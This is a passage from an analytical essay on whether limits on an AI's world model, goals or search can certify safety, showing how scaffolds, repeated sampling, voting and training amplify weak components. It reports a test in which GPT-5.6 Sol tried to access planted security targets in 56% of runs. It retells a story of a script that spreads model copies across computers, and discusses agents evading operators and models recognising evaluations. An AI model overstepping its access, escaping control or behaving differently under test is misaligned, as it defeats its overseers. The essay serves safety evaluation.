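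For each tenfold increase in training computation, a program could search about 15 times less and play equally well. For example, if a network needs to search 150 nodes to play at a given level, a network with ten times the training computation needs to search only about 10. This relationship held until the search was down to a single node.

A trade-off of this kind has the product form. If T is the training computation and N is the number of nodes, programs of equal strength lie on curves where

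$$T^{1.18} \times N = \text{constant}$$

because 10^1.18 is about 15. So an evaluator who certified a Hex program as weak because it examined only 10 positions per move would have to withdraw the certificate after further training. The formula has limits, since for any one network the gain from a larger search eventually levelled off. Jones also measured computation, not the strength of a component. Training improved the network's judgement of moves and positions, while the rules of the game, which serve as the world model, were exact throughout.

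AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, shows how much search can add to a well-trained network. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports the program's Elo ratings with and without tree search. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about three games in four.

| Program | Elo |
| --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
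| AlphaGo Fan, with search | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, with search | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |

Without tree search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated only 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015. Search raised its rating by 2,130 points. Taken literally, this gap means the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program, although ratings so far apart give only a rough estimate.

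Whether search was necessary therefore depends on the standard of play. A threshold that ruled out any program without tree search would have been right about play at AlphaGo Zero's full strength, but wrong about nearly matching a program that had beaten a professional. Even with search removed, the network kept what it had learned from search during training. In each training game, the program ran 1,600 simulated continuations per move, and the network learned to predict which moves they favoured.

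### Strong chess without tree search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to play chess without tree search. They had Stockfish, a leading chess engine that does search, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion training examples. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates and played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

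The model reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in training, so memorisation can't explain that score.

| Program | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | 1992 | 82.0% |
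| AlphaZero, with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, with search | 2858 | 99.6% |

The ratings in this table come from games between programs, so they aren't comparable with the 2895 rating. Leela's network without tree search was rated only 52 points below AlphaZero with tree search, so a better network had replaced nearly all the benefit of AlphaZero's search. But search still added 440 points to Leela's rating.

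The transformer's rating against other programs on Lichess was 2299, lower than its headline rating. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: humans resign lost games that programs would keep playing, programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. When many moves were almost certain to win, the transformer could also switch between winning plans without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%.

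"Without search" is also too strong. The transformer compares every legal move before choosing, so in a broad sense it searches one move deep. A small version that named a move directly solved 65.7% of puzzles, against 83.3% for one that compared moves, although Ruoss and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the first version having less training data. The network may also look ahead internally, as Jenner and colleagues found Leela's network does. Stockfish, which searches, used about 8,864 days of computing time to produce the training labels, so much of the search was done before training.

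Later networks are stronger. According to Ruoss and colleagues, the networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, outperform theirs at a similar size with less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a Leela network that chooses its move in a single pass and, according to the Leela team, plays at grandmaster level. In the paper's own match, the network won all five games against a human rated above 2100, which is much weaker evidence because grandmasters are usually rated several hundred points higher. The strongest engines still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives their April 2026 ratings as 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a different scale from Lichess ratings.

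These results rule out the minimum as a general rule for game-playing programs, at least when the evaluator measures only the search that runs during play. They don't support the average either, because none of the networks lacked every form of search. The product fits best over the range that Jones tested. When another component seems to make up for missing search in chess or Go, the search often happened during training, so an evaluator who finds no search in a finished system should also check whether its training data came from a system that searched.

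### Components from outside the model

A component can also come from outside the model. A goal is the easiest to supply, because a user can write it in the prompt. A scaffold can repeat the goal before every step, so that the model only has to keep it for one step at a time. Repetition may not be enough for a model that follows the pattern of its earlier actions instead of its instructions, as some of the models that inherited GPT-4o-mini's drift did, but the scaffold can also leave those actions out of the prompt.

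A simulator can replace the world model, because an agent that can't predict what an action will do can try it in the simulator. A live environment serves the same purpose when failures do little harm, as Brooks's remark that the world is its own best model suggests. For example, a thief who can try every combination on a lock doesn't need to know how the lock works, but this approach can fail if an alarm goes off after the third attempt.

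An ordinary program can supply the search. DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, keeps a store of short computer programs that attempt to solve a mathematical problem. It repeats four steps:

1. It selects some of the best programs so far and puts them in a prompt.
2. A language model writes a new version.
3. An evaluator runs the new version and scores the result.
4. The system stores it if it works, and good scores make it more likely to appear in later prompts.

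In this way, FunSearch found larger cap sets (sets of points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions than any previously known. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, applies a similar loop to longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method for such matrices.

The language model in this loop doesn't need to remember its earlier attempts, hold a goal between calls or predict whether its program will work. A test showing that it is weak at all three would therefore reveal little about the system. The model must sometimes propose an improvement, because selection can't help if every proposal is useless. In this respect the loop is like the product, where one component at zero makes the whole zero. The loop also needs a quick and reliable score. Mathematics and programming often provide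 one, but a would-be attacker usually can't run a real attack thousands of times and keep the best version.

### One model, two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a scaffold can change the measured ability of the same weights. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from September 2026 on two harnesses (scaffolds for running a test). The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

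The best scores, published on the same day, were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. They came from different reasoning settings, so it would be fairer to compare scores at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, so better memory more than made up for less reasoning. Memory isn't one of the three components, but an agent that works out a game's rules needs it to keep that world model from one turn to the next. An evaluator who tested only the Standard harness at low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model that could complete almost everything.

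The model itself still matters. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% on the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that with retained reasoning and condensed conversations, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. If the tripling applies to the 7.8% score, Sol reached only about 23%, which is still below Astra's score on the Standard harness.

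ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could execute its own code. For each game, Astra wrote tools that included models of the game's state, search algorithms and planners. In a maze with guards, it began with a program that found routes, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. Astra thus supplied its own external world model and search. A limit on its latent planning depth would be a poor guide to how such a system performs, because a program can search thousands of steps ahead. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which makes them easier to capture in a short program than most real situations.

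### A script for paperclips

A 2022 forum essay, *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, described something similar before such systems existed. It criticizes people who say a model must be more powerful to be dangerous, because they "rarely specify any conservative bound on that requirement". Its thought experiment concerns a language model that gives extremely good answers but has weaknesses that seem enough to show it is safe. The model has no desires and no memory between calls. It can't do more coherent thinking than a human could in about ten seconds, and it has no information about its own circumstances.

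A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short script. The script calls a language model to list ideas, calls it again to write code for each idea, and runs the code. The user reads the script and decides not to run it.

Otherwise, the essay continues, the script might crash or order far too many paperclips. Or, in one of the calls, the model might detect that the separate attempts are badly coordinated and write a better version of the script. Later versions recover from errors, spread to other computers and record their results in a shared database, until many copies of the model work together as one system. The essay concludes that the danger comes from how good the answers are, and that an agent is simply an effective tool that good answers make possible.

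The script's text supplies the goal, and its loop supplies a crude search that at first tries every idea instead of comparing them. The model supplies knowledge of the world in short bursts. So the story is like system Q, where one very strong component makes up for the weakness of another. It doesn't suggest that a collection of uniformly weak parts would be dangerous.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* objected that the essay presents an intuition as if it were an argument, and called its claim that agency is independent of optimisation power false under any reasonable definitions. This seems partly right, because the essay's model chooses the script by foreseeing what it would do, and so has at least some of the planning ability it is supposed to lack.

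The story also needs many steps to succeed in a row. The script as printed would fail at once because it misspells a variable name and would ask for code to carry out an empty suggestion. According to the essay, the script also calls the model by an invented file name. These mistakes are easy to correct, and a model that can run code will often correct them, as Astra's checking of its own predictions suggests. The spread to other computers and the growing coordination are much less certain, and the essay gives no estimate of how likely they are.

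The user also has to run the script. The essay acknowledges that this looks like a real advantage of systems that aren't agents, since an agent might try to persuade the user. But the advantage comes from the user's decision, not from any weakness in the model, and it disappears if the scaffold runs code automatically, as many now do.

### Whether borrowed parts fit

A commenter on owencb's essay doubted that a borrowed component works as well as one that developed with the rest of the system, and AlphaGo Zero provides some support for this doubt. Silver and colleagues used the same games to train programs with either separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions or a single network for both. Combining the networks added about 600 Elo points, which they attribute partly to faster computation but mainly to a shared representation that serves both purposes. The combined network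 was slightly worse at predicting moves, so an evaluator who measured only move prediction would have ranked the stronger program lower.

The ARC-AGI-3 results also suggest that a harness works better when it suits the model, since the one with features that OpenAI had designed for its own models did much better than the neutral one. Testing a model with a generic harness may therefore underestimate what a developer could get from it.

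Poor fit reduces the benefit of a borrowed component but doesn't necessarily make the system safe. In the table of invented strengths, system Q has an ability of 1.5 under the product, so poor fit would have to remove more than a third of that ability to bring Q below the danger threshold. The loss can be small. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer and Stockfish were separate programs with different designs, but a simple rule for when to let Stockfish choose the move was enough to help the transformer finish its won games. An evaluator who wanted to rely on poor fit in a safety argument would have to measure the loss with the best components that someone could attach, including ones trained to work with the model.

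## How repetition, voting and training strengthen a weak component

Running a model many times, taking a vote among its answers or training it further can strengthen a weak component without attaching anything to it. Such amplification can raise a system's success rate far above what a test of single attempts measures, and simple arithmetic shows how large the increase can be.

### Many attempts and a checker

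If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, it succeeds at least once in k tries with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The evaluator in the maze example needed 300 failures in a row to show that the model's success rate was below about 1%. But a model that succeeds on about 1% of tries has a 95% chance of solving a maze at least once in 300 tries, so the test doesn't rule out success by a user who can try as often as the evaluator did.

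The user also has to recognise the success. Suppose software keeps trying until a checker accepts an answer, and the checker accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. The accepted answer is then right with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}$$

Suppose a model gets 1% of its attempts right, and a checker accepts every right answer. If the checker also accepts 0.1% of wrong answers, 91% of the answers it accepts are right. That share falls to 50% if it accepts 1% of wrong answers, and to 9% if it accepts 10%. More attempts don't change these figures. A checker therefore makes a weak model reliable only if it accepts wrong answers much less often than the model finds right ones.

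*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. One set was SWE-bench Lite, which contains real bugs from public software. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of these bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. At the prices of the time, 250 attempts cost about $1.80 per bug. Five attempts with this model also fixed more bugs than one attempt with GPT-4o, for less than a third of the price.

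These gains are large, but much smaller than the formula would give for the average success rate. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000 attempts each. If its chance of success had been 0.02% per attempt on every problem, it would have solved about 86% of them. Most of the problems must therefore have been much harder for the model than the average suggests. To predict what repetition can achieve, an evaluator needs the success rate on each problem.

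Repetition can't help where the chance of success is zero. None of the eight Pythia models solved any of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each problem, which Brown and colleagues tentatively attribute to a lack of code in the models' training. By the rule of three, this result still allows a success rate of up to 0.03% on any one problem.

Repeated sampling loses most of its benefit without an automatic checker. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of problems with 100 samples and for 98.4% with 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues picked one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a reward model (a network trained to score answers), their best method improved only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range, because majority voting won't select a right answer that appears once in a thousand samples. Automatic checkers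 can also be unreliable. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave inconsistent results on the same solution.

The models in that study are far behind current ones, but repetition still seems to help newer models. In McFadyen and colleagues' 2026 results on medical questions, the best of several submissions did clearly better than the first.

### A vote on every step

Voting works without a checker. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a chain of 100 steps without error only 37% of the time, since 0.99^100 is 0.37. Now suppose three independent runs vote on each step. If a single run is wrong with probability a, at least two of the three are wrong with probability

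$$3a^2-2a^3$$

For a = 1% this is about 0.03%, and the chain succeeds about 97% of the time.

Voting increases errors when the error rate is above one half. On a choice between two options with a 60% error rate, a majority vote of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority vote of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. Adding votes only makes the model's most common answer more likely to win.

For voting to help, the runs also have to make different mistakes. If a model gets the same 1% of steps wrong in every run, all the votes agree, and the chain succeeds 37% of the time however many runs vote. So an evaluator can't tell from 99% step accuracy alone whether voting would raise the chain's success rate to 97% or leave it at 37%, but could find out by running the same steps several times.

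### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In 1951, the physicists Keith Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann tried to design reliable circuits from parts that were right 51% of the time. According to *reliable organization of unreliable* (2012), a blog post that quotes the book *Turing's Cathedral*, their circuits gradually improved the signal, and the two physicists came close to showing the improvement was exponential.

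Discussions with them influenced the mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He treated error as an essential part of how a machine works, and his voters could fail like any other part. If a voter reverses its result with probability ε, and each of its three inputs is independently wrong with probability a, its output is wrong with probability

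$$\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)(3a^2-2a^3)$$

If each voter's own error rate, ε, is below one half, the output can't be more reliable than the last voter. If ε is 1/6 or more, passing a signal through many layers of these voters brings its error rate to one half, and the information is lost. This design therefore needs voters that are right more than five-sixths of the time, so 51% isn't enough.

To avoid the limit set by the last voter, von Neumann carried each signal on a bundle of lines, with units that suppress the minority in each bundle. *Self correcting two dimensional arrays* (Gacs, 1989) describes his result that any circuit of N perfect parts can be replaced by one with on the order of N log N faulty parts that computes the same function with high probability. According to *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, von Neumann was still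 unhappy with the result because he had to assume better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

Ordinary software can count the votes among a language model's answers and almost never miscounts, so errors in this step aren't a problem unless another call to the model judges the answers.

#### Boosting a learner that barely beats chance

Training allows a stronger result. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, considered algorithms that receive labelled examples and produce a rule for answering a yes-or-no question about new cases. He proved that if an efficient algorithm can do slightly better than guessing on some class of questions, another efficient algorithm can reach any accuracy short of 100%. The method, boosting, works as follows:

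1. Train a first rule on ordinary examples.
2. Train a second rule on a mixture of examples, half of which the first rule gets right and half of which it gets wrong.
3. Train a third rule on examples where the first two disagree.
4. Take the majority vote of the three.

If each of the three rules has an error rate of at most a on the kind of examples it was trained on, their majority vote has an error rate of at most 3a² − 2a³. Three independent voters would have the same bound, but here the rules correct each other's mistakes because of how their training examples are chosen. Voting among rules that all learned from the same kind of examples doesn't generally work. If a starts at 40%, repeating the procedure with the combined rule as the new starting point lowers the error to 35%, 28%, 20%, 10%, 3% and then 0.2%. These six rounds need at most 729 of the original weak rules.

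The theorem requires the weak algorithm to beat chance by some margin on every possible distribution of examples, including one made up entirely of cases that earlier rules got wrong. An advantage on one distribution isn't enough, because Schapire cites a proof by Kearns and Valiant that some functions can be learned weakly but not strongly when every input is equally likely. A language model that makes the right choice in 51% of test mazes therefore doesn't meet the condition unless training can also give it an advantage on the mazes it fails.

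### When the bound has to be close to chance

Where repetition, voting or training can amplify a weak component, the threshold for calling it too weak to matter has to be close to chance level, because amplification can bring a system that is reliably above chance to almost any level of success. With a good checker, the threshold may have to be far lower. The exact conditions differ between the three methods.

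| Route | Strength that is enough | Other conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repetition with a checker | a success rate well above the checker's rate of accepting wrong answers | independent attempts, harmless failures |
| Voting | at every step, the right answer is more likely than any one wrong answer | independent errors, comparable answers, a task that splits into steps |
| Boosting | a margin above 50% on every distribution of examples | labelled examples, further training |

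In a vote among many options, the right answer can win with far less than half the votes. If a model picks the right one of ten options 15% of the time and each of the others about 9% of the time, the right option will almost always win a large enough vote.

### A million moves without an error

A striking demonstration of voting uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, it takes at least 2^D − 1 moves. In 2025, language models working alone could usually solve it with five or six disks but failed completely with more. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used voting to solve it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025).

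In the MAKER system, each call to the model makes a single move. The call receives the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the new position. Several calls vote on each move, and an answer wins once it is k votes ahead of every other. The system discards responses that are too long or badly formatted, because these often come from confused reasoning.

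If a vote is right with probability p above one half, and errors are independent, the chance of completing all s moves is

$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

This assumes the worst case, in which all the wrong votes agree. The lead k needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of s, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per move. Applied to the 20-disk puzzle with a target of 95%, the formula gives these figures:

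| Share of right votes | Lead needed | Average votes per move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 51% | 421 | about 21,000 |

A model that is right 51% of the time could in principle complete the task, but it would need about 22 billion calls. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model without built-in reasoning, and required a lead of three votes to accept a move. The system made every move correctly.

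The errors weren't fully independent. With long and badly formatted responses included, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent. One move took 18 votes. In the published samples of wrong answers to it, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. In two of these samples, it chose the same wrong move but recorded different new positions, so the system counted them as votes for different answers.

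This tested execution rather than search, because the strategy in the prompt reduced each move to a short rule and the model didn't have to look ahead. Meyerson and colleagues report preliminary work in which the model also proposed ways to split a problem and voted on them. It multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that models can do the splitting themselves, although the way to split up multiplication is very familiar.

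Meyerson and colleagues expect splitting a task to make AI safer, because each call sees little of the task, so calls are easier to audit and less able to collude. This may be right for a builder who wants to keep control. But splitting also makes a component bound less reliable, because a single call can score near zero on tests of memory, planning and lasting goals while the whole system carries out a million steps.

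### Steps that voting cannot fix

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the same approach to Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n pieces swap places on a line by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or only 168 for n = 12. The prompt again contained the strategy. Most moves had almost no errors, but from n = 12 upward the model o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time, so voting fails at those moves however many votes there are.

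A different scaffold got past this limit, which an evaluator could mistake for a firm one. When votes on a move disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had the model write out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the previous one, and then took a vote on what these continuations implied for the current move. With this method o4-mini could solve the puzzle up to n = 13, whereas one-move calls failed beyond n = 11. The method still can't catch a move that the model gets wrong every time, because it looks ahead only when votes disagree.

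Different models also had trouble with largely different moves, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that combining models could help. That would weaken any bound based on votes among copies of one model.

### What training adds

Fine-tuning sometimes adds little. In Xu and colleagues' tests of latent planning, models generally did almost as well with a few solved examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning. But the much deeper searches by Saparov and colleagues' networks showed that the gain depends on the choice of training problems. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model only on the hard task of interest could therefore badly underestimate what training can do.

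Training can also teach a network to give directly the right answers that a system first found by a slower method, such as written reasoning or search. AlphaGo Zero did this with the moves that its tree search favoured. Xu and colleagues did something similar with text when they gradually removed the written steps from a small transformer's training. This doubled its latent depth to six steps, still well short of the twenty needed to match written reasoning.

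Repetition can supply the answers for such training. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each practice maze. If it tries each maze 300 times, it will solve about 95% of them at least once, and a developer can use a checker to find the correct routes and train the model on them. If the training works, the model will solve more mazes at the first attempt, and users will need neither the checker nor the retries. A checker for practice problems could therefore be enough even where the real task has none, as long as the skill carries over.

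Someone with access to a model's activations may be able to strengthen a weak component without training. Hanna and Ameisen improved some models' choice between "a" and "an" by multiplying the models' planning features by five.

### Where amplification stops

Some actions allow no second try, because a failure alerts someone or destroys the opportunity. If each failed attempt ends the project with probability d, the formula for the checker gives the chance of ever succeeding, with d in place of f. Repetition can therefore multiply the chance of success by at most 1/d. For example, if each try has a 1% chance of success and d = 10%, unlimited tries give only a 9% chance of ever succeeding.

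Most steps of a long task can be repeated. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the system. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. A system can freely retry actions that change nothing outside it. It can also vote on an irreversible action before taking it, so having only one chance to act limits repetition much more than it limits voting.

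Checkers that are easy to run exist mainly for work that a computer can test, for example by seeing whether a program runs, and are rare where success depends on how people react. Debate between copies of a model isn't a dependable substitute. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) gives reliability guarantees for some networks of agents but excludes debate in general, because the messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

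Other tasks are hard to divide. If one call has to make 1,000 dependent decisions, each right 99% of the time, only about 0.004% of calls get all of them right, and the cost of running MAKER grows exponentially with the number of decisions per call. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important problems are hard to divide. Routine work probably divides well, but a new idea may be a single step, and if the model almost never produces it, repetition, voting and training have little to amplify.

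Voting takes few votes to work well when a model is right most of the time, but many when its accuracy is near chance. Shared errors also limit how much voting helps when every vote comes from one model with one prompt. Rewording the prompt or using several models can reduce this problem.

The limits that apply to a serious harm depend on its stages. Preparation often happens in private, where failures have few consequences and a system can test parts of its work, so an evaluator should expect amplification to work well there. The limits are more likely to hold at the few stages where other people can notice and respond. A claim that a component is too weak to matter is therefore most credible for a step that every route to the harm includes, that can't be tested beforehand and that allows only one try. The evaluator has to show that the harm has such a step, since a system too weak for one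 route could otherwise take another.

### A measured strength and an allowance

A component bound should then apply to the measured strength multiplied by an allowance for amplification:

$$A \times u \le D - m$$

Here u is the upper confidence limit on the measured strength, and A is the largest factor by which amplification could raise that strength. As before, D is the danger threshold and m is the margin.

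The evaluator can calculate A for repetition. With a perfect checker and harmless failures, A is at most the number of tries. Suppose the danger threshold is a 10% chance of at least one success, and a user can make 300 tries. The success rate per try then has to be below 0.035%, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 8,500 failures in a row. At this threshold and confidence level, the evaluator needs about 28 test trials for every try the user could make, before adding any margin. If one failure in ten ends the project, A is at most 10, so a measured limit of 1% per try gives at most a 10% chance of success, which meets the threshold with no margin.

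No fixed factor can account for the effect of voting, because a rise in accuracy from 49% to 51% on a two-way choice can turn almost certain failure into almost certain success. To rule out success through voting, the evaluator has to find a necessary step where some wrong answer is more common than the right one, and show that this stays true with reworded prompts and with other models a user could add.

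The allowance for training has to come from experiments, and it can easily be too small. A factor of two would have covered the rise from four to eight latent steps in Qwen3-32B, but not the 20 steps that Saparov and colleagues' small networks reached with a better mix of training problems.

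## Whether a bound on a component tracks danger

Even with a generous allowance for amplification, a bound on a component is useful only if serious harm requires that component. The strength of a component can be only loosely related to the danger of a system. A computer worm can do serious harm with little world model or search, while a chess engine has strong search and poses little danger.

### Harm without agency, and agency without harm

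A program can cause widespread disruption with practically no world model, goal representation or search. In January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer infected about 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes, and its traffic disrupted cash machines and flights. The worm was only 376 bytes long. Each infected machine picked internet addresses at random and sent a copy of the worm to each one. The worm kept no record of where it had been, predicted nothing, represented no outcome and compared no options.

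Only about one address in 57,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so each copy had less than a 0.002% chance of success. But a machine that sent 4,000 copies a second would find a new victim about every 14 seconds, and each victim then sent copies of its own. Failed attempts had no consequences, so repetition could make up for almost any weakness.

The worm didn't need to plan because people had done the planning. Someone had found the flaw, and the worm's author wrote a program to exploit it. A language model that wrote such a program in a single answer could cause great damage without pursuing a goal itself.

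The chess engine Stockfish has an exact model of chess, a clear goal and a very deep search, but it is harmless. It can only output chess moves. Its world model also covers only chess, so connecting it to a power station would make it no more dangerous. A general-purpose agent that could only send moves to a chess server would be harmless only because its outputs are limited, and would stop being harmless if it found another way to act.

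Stockfish is consistent with the safety argument, which requires only that the three components be necessary for harm, not sufficient. It is a problem only for someone who uses component strength to trigger further testing, because every good chess program would then need testing. The Slammer worm did harm with all three components near zero, so an argument that certifies systems as safe because their components are weak fails unless it excludes harms of this kind.

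### Which harms need the components

The argument already applies only to harms that require effective pursuit of an outcome over many steps. The Slammer worm took billions of steps, so the number of steps can't be what matters. But the worm couldn't adapt. When network operators blocked the one port it used, it had no way to switch to another. An agent with a world model might have noticed the block and looked for a way around it.

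This suggests restricting the argument to harms that a system can cause only by adapting to obstacles its makers didn't foresee, including people who try to stop it. That restriction isn't enough, because bacteria adapt to new antibiotics without any model of medicine. They reproduce in huge numbers, and the few that survive the drug multiply. Blind variation can replace foresight when a system gets enough tries, so the argument must also be limited to harms where failed tries set the system back. It also requires that no person or outside program supplies the missing component.

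| Harm | Would a weak component prevent it? |
| --- | --- |
| A person gets a dangerous recipe from one answer | no, because the person supplies the goal and the plan |
| A worm spreads by fixed instructions | no, because nothing has to adapt |
| An agent deletes a company's backups by mistake | no, because one wrong action is enough |
| An agent evades its operators for months, and one mistake would expose it | perhaps, if nothing outside the agent makes up for the weakness |

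The restriction makes the argument hold for the harm in the last row, but leaves the other three to other safety measures. This is still useful, because the escape of a capable system from human control is among the harms people worry about most. Stockfish's case shows that the evaluator also has to measure the components in the domain where the harm would happen, which here means measuring the AI's model of computer systems and the people who run them. Accuracy on mazes and Othello boards is at best indirect evidence of how good that model is.

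### What developers limit instead

Google and OpenAI base their thresholds on what a model can do, usually with tools and other help, not on the strength of any internal component.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and defines a "critical capability level" for each, which is the minimal set of capabilities the model would need. It also defines "tracked capability levels" for harms that are significant but not severe. If a model reaches none of these levels, Google considers the risk acceptable, because the model shouldn't have the capabilities that the harm requires. This is the same inference as in the safety argument, but about capabilities instead of components, and the levels serve as a certificate as well as a trigger.

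Testing capabilities instead of components avoids the problem of how components combine. If a good world model makes up for poor search, the system completes the task, and the evaluator doesn't need to know why. Google aims to test models with suitable scaffolds and extra computation, so that the results cover the systems people are likely to build with them. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, to leave a margin for progress between assessments.

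Google's levels for misalignment, where a system pursues ends its developers didn't intend, are the closest to thresholds on the components. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) described two levels of instrumental reasoning, which is reasoning about the means to an end. The 2026 version replaced them with a single tracked level.

| Level | Condition | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 (2025) | Google can't rule out that the model knows enough about its situation, and can evade basic oversight well enough, to undermine human control significantly | illustrative |
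| Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 (2025) | Google can't detect or rule out this risk even when it monitors the model's relevant outputs, including its working notes | illustrative |
| Stealth and Situational Awareness (2026) | almost the same wording as Level 1 | requires periodic assessments of the remaining risk |

Instrumental reasoning overlaps with search, and situational awareness is a world model of the system's own circumstances. But the levels depend on what these abilities make possible, so a model could reach a level with poor planning and excellent knowledge, or the reverse. The words "can't rule out" also put the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is safe, as equivalence testing does for a claim of equivalence. If Google applies this wording strictly, a careless test isn't enough to keep a model below a level.

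Google can still accept the risk of releasing a model that reaches the tracked level if the safeguards are good enough, or if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that the harm requires. A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Something like a weak goal can therefore help justify releasing the model, but the framework sets no numerical threshold for how weak it has to be.

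#### OpenAI's finding on Astra

A model meets OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

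OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days later, replaced this with a firm judgement that Astra meets the threshold. In tests led by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. So the earlier alarm was right, and acting on it before the evidence was complete had caused some weeks of delay. Astra got very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the same weights, so an evaluator who had instead set a bound on a component would have had to choose which score to use.

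OpenAI also tested what its models would do with such abilities. It gave them the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to access those targets in 56% of tests. Astra never did, although it is the more capable hacker. A limit on world model or search would therefore have ranked Astra as the more dangerous model, which would be wrong for unauthorised attacks in this test but right for misuse by someone who got past the safeguards. OpenAI ran the test itself in one simulated setting, so the result is weak evidence of how Astra behaves elsewhere.

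Tests of capability also give only lower bounds, particularly when a model can tell that it is being tested. This may apply to Google's newest model, which the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses against both critical and tracked levels for loss of control. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the report, the blogger thezvi notes that the model recognises evaluations much more often than before, with mixed evidence on how much this affects the results. Measuring the model's internals would help here because it doesn't rely on the model's behaviour, though activations could also differ between a test and real use.

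### What many agents did together

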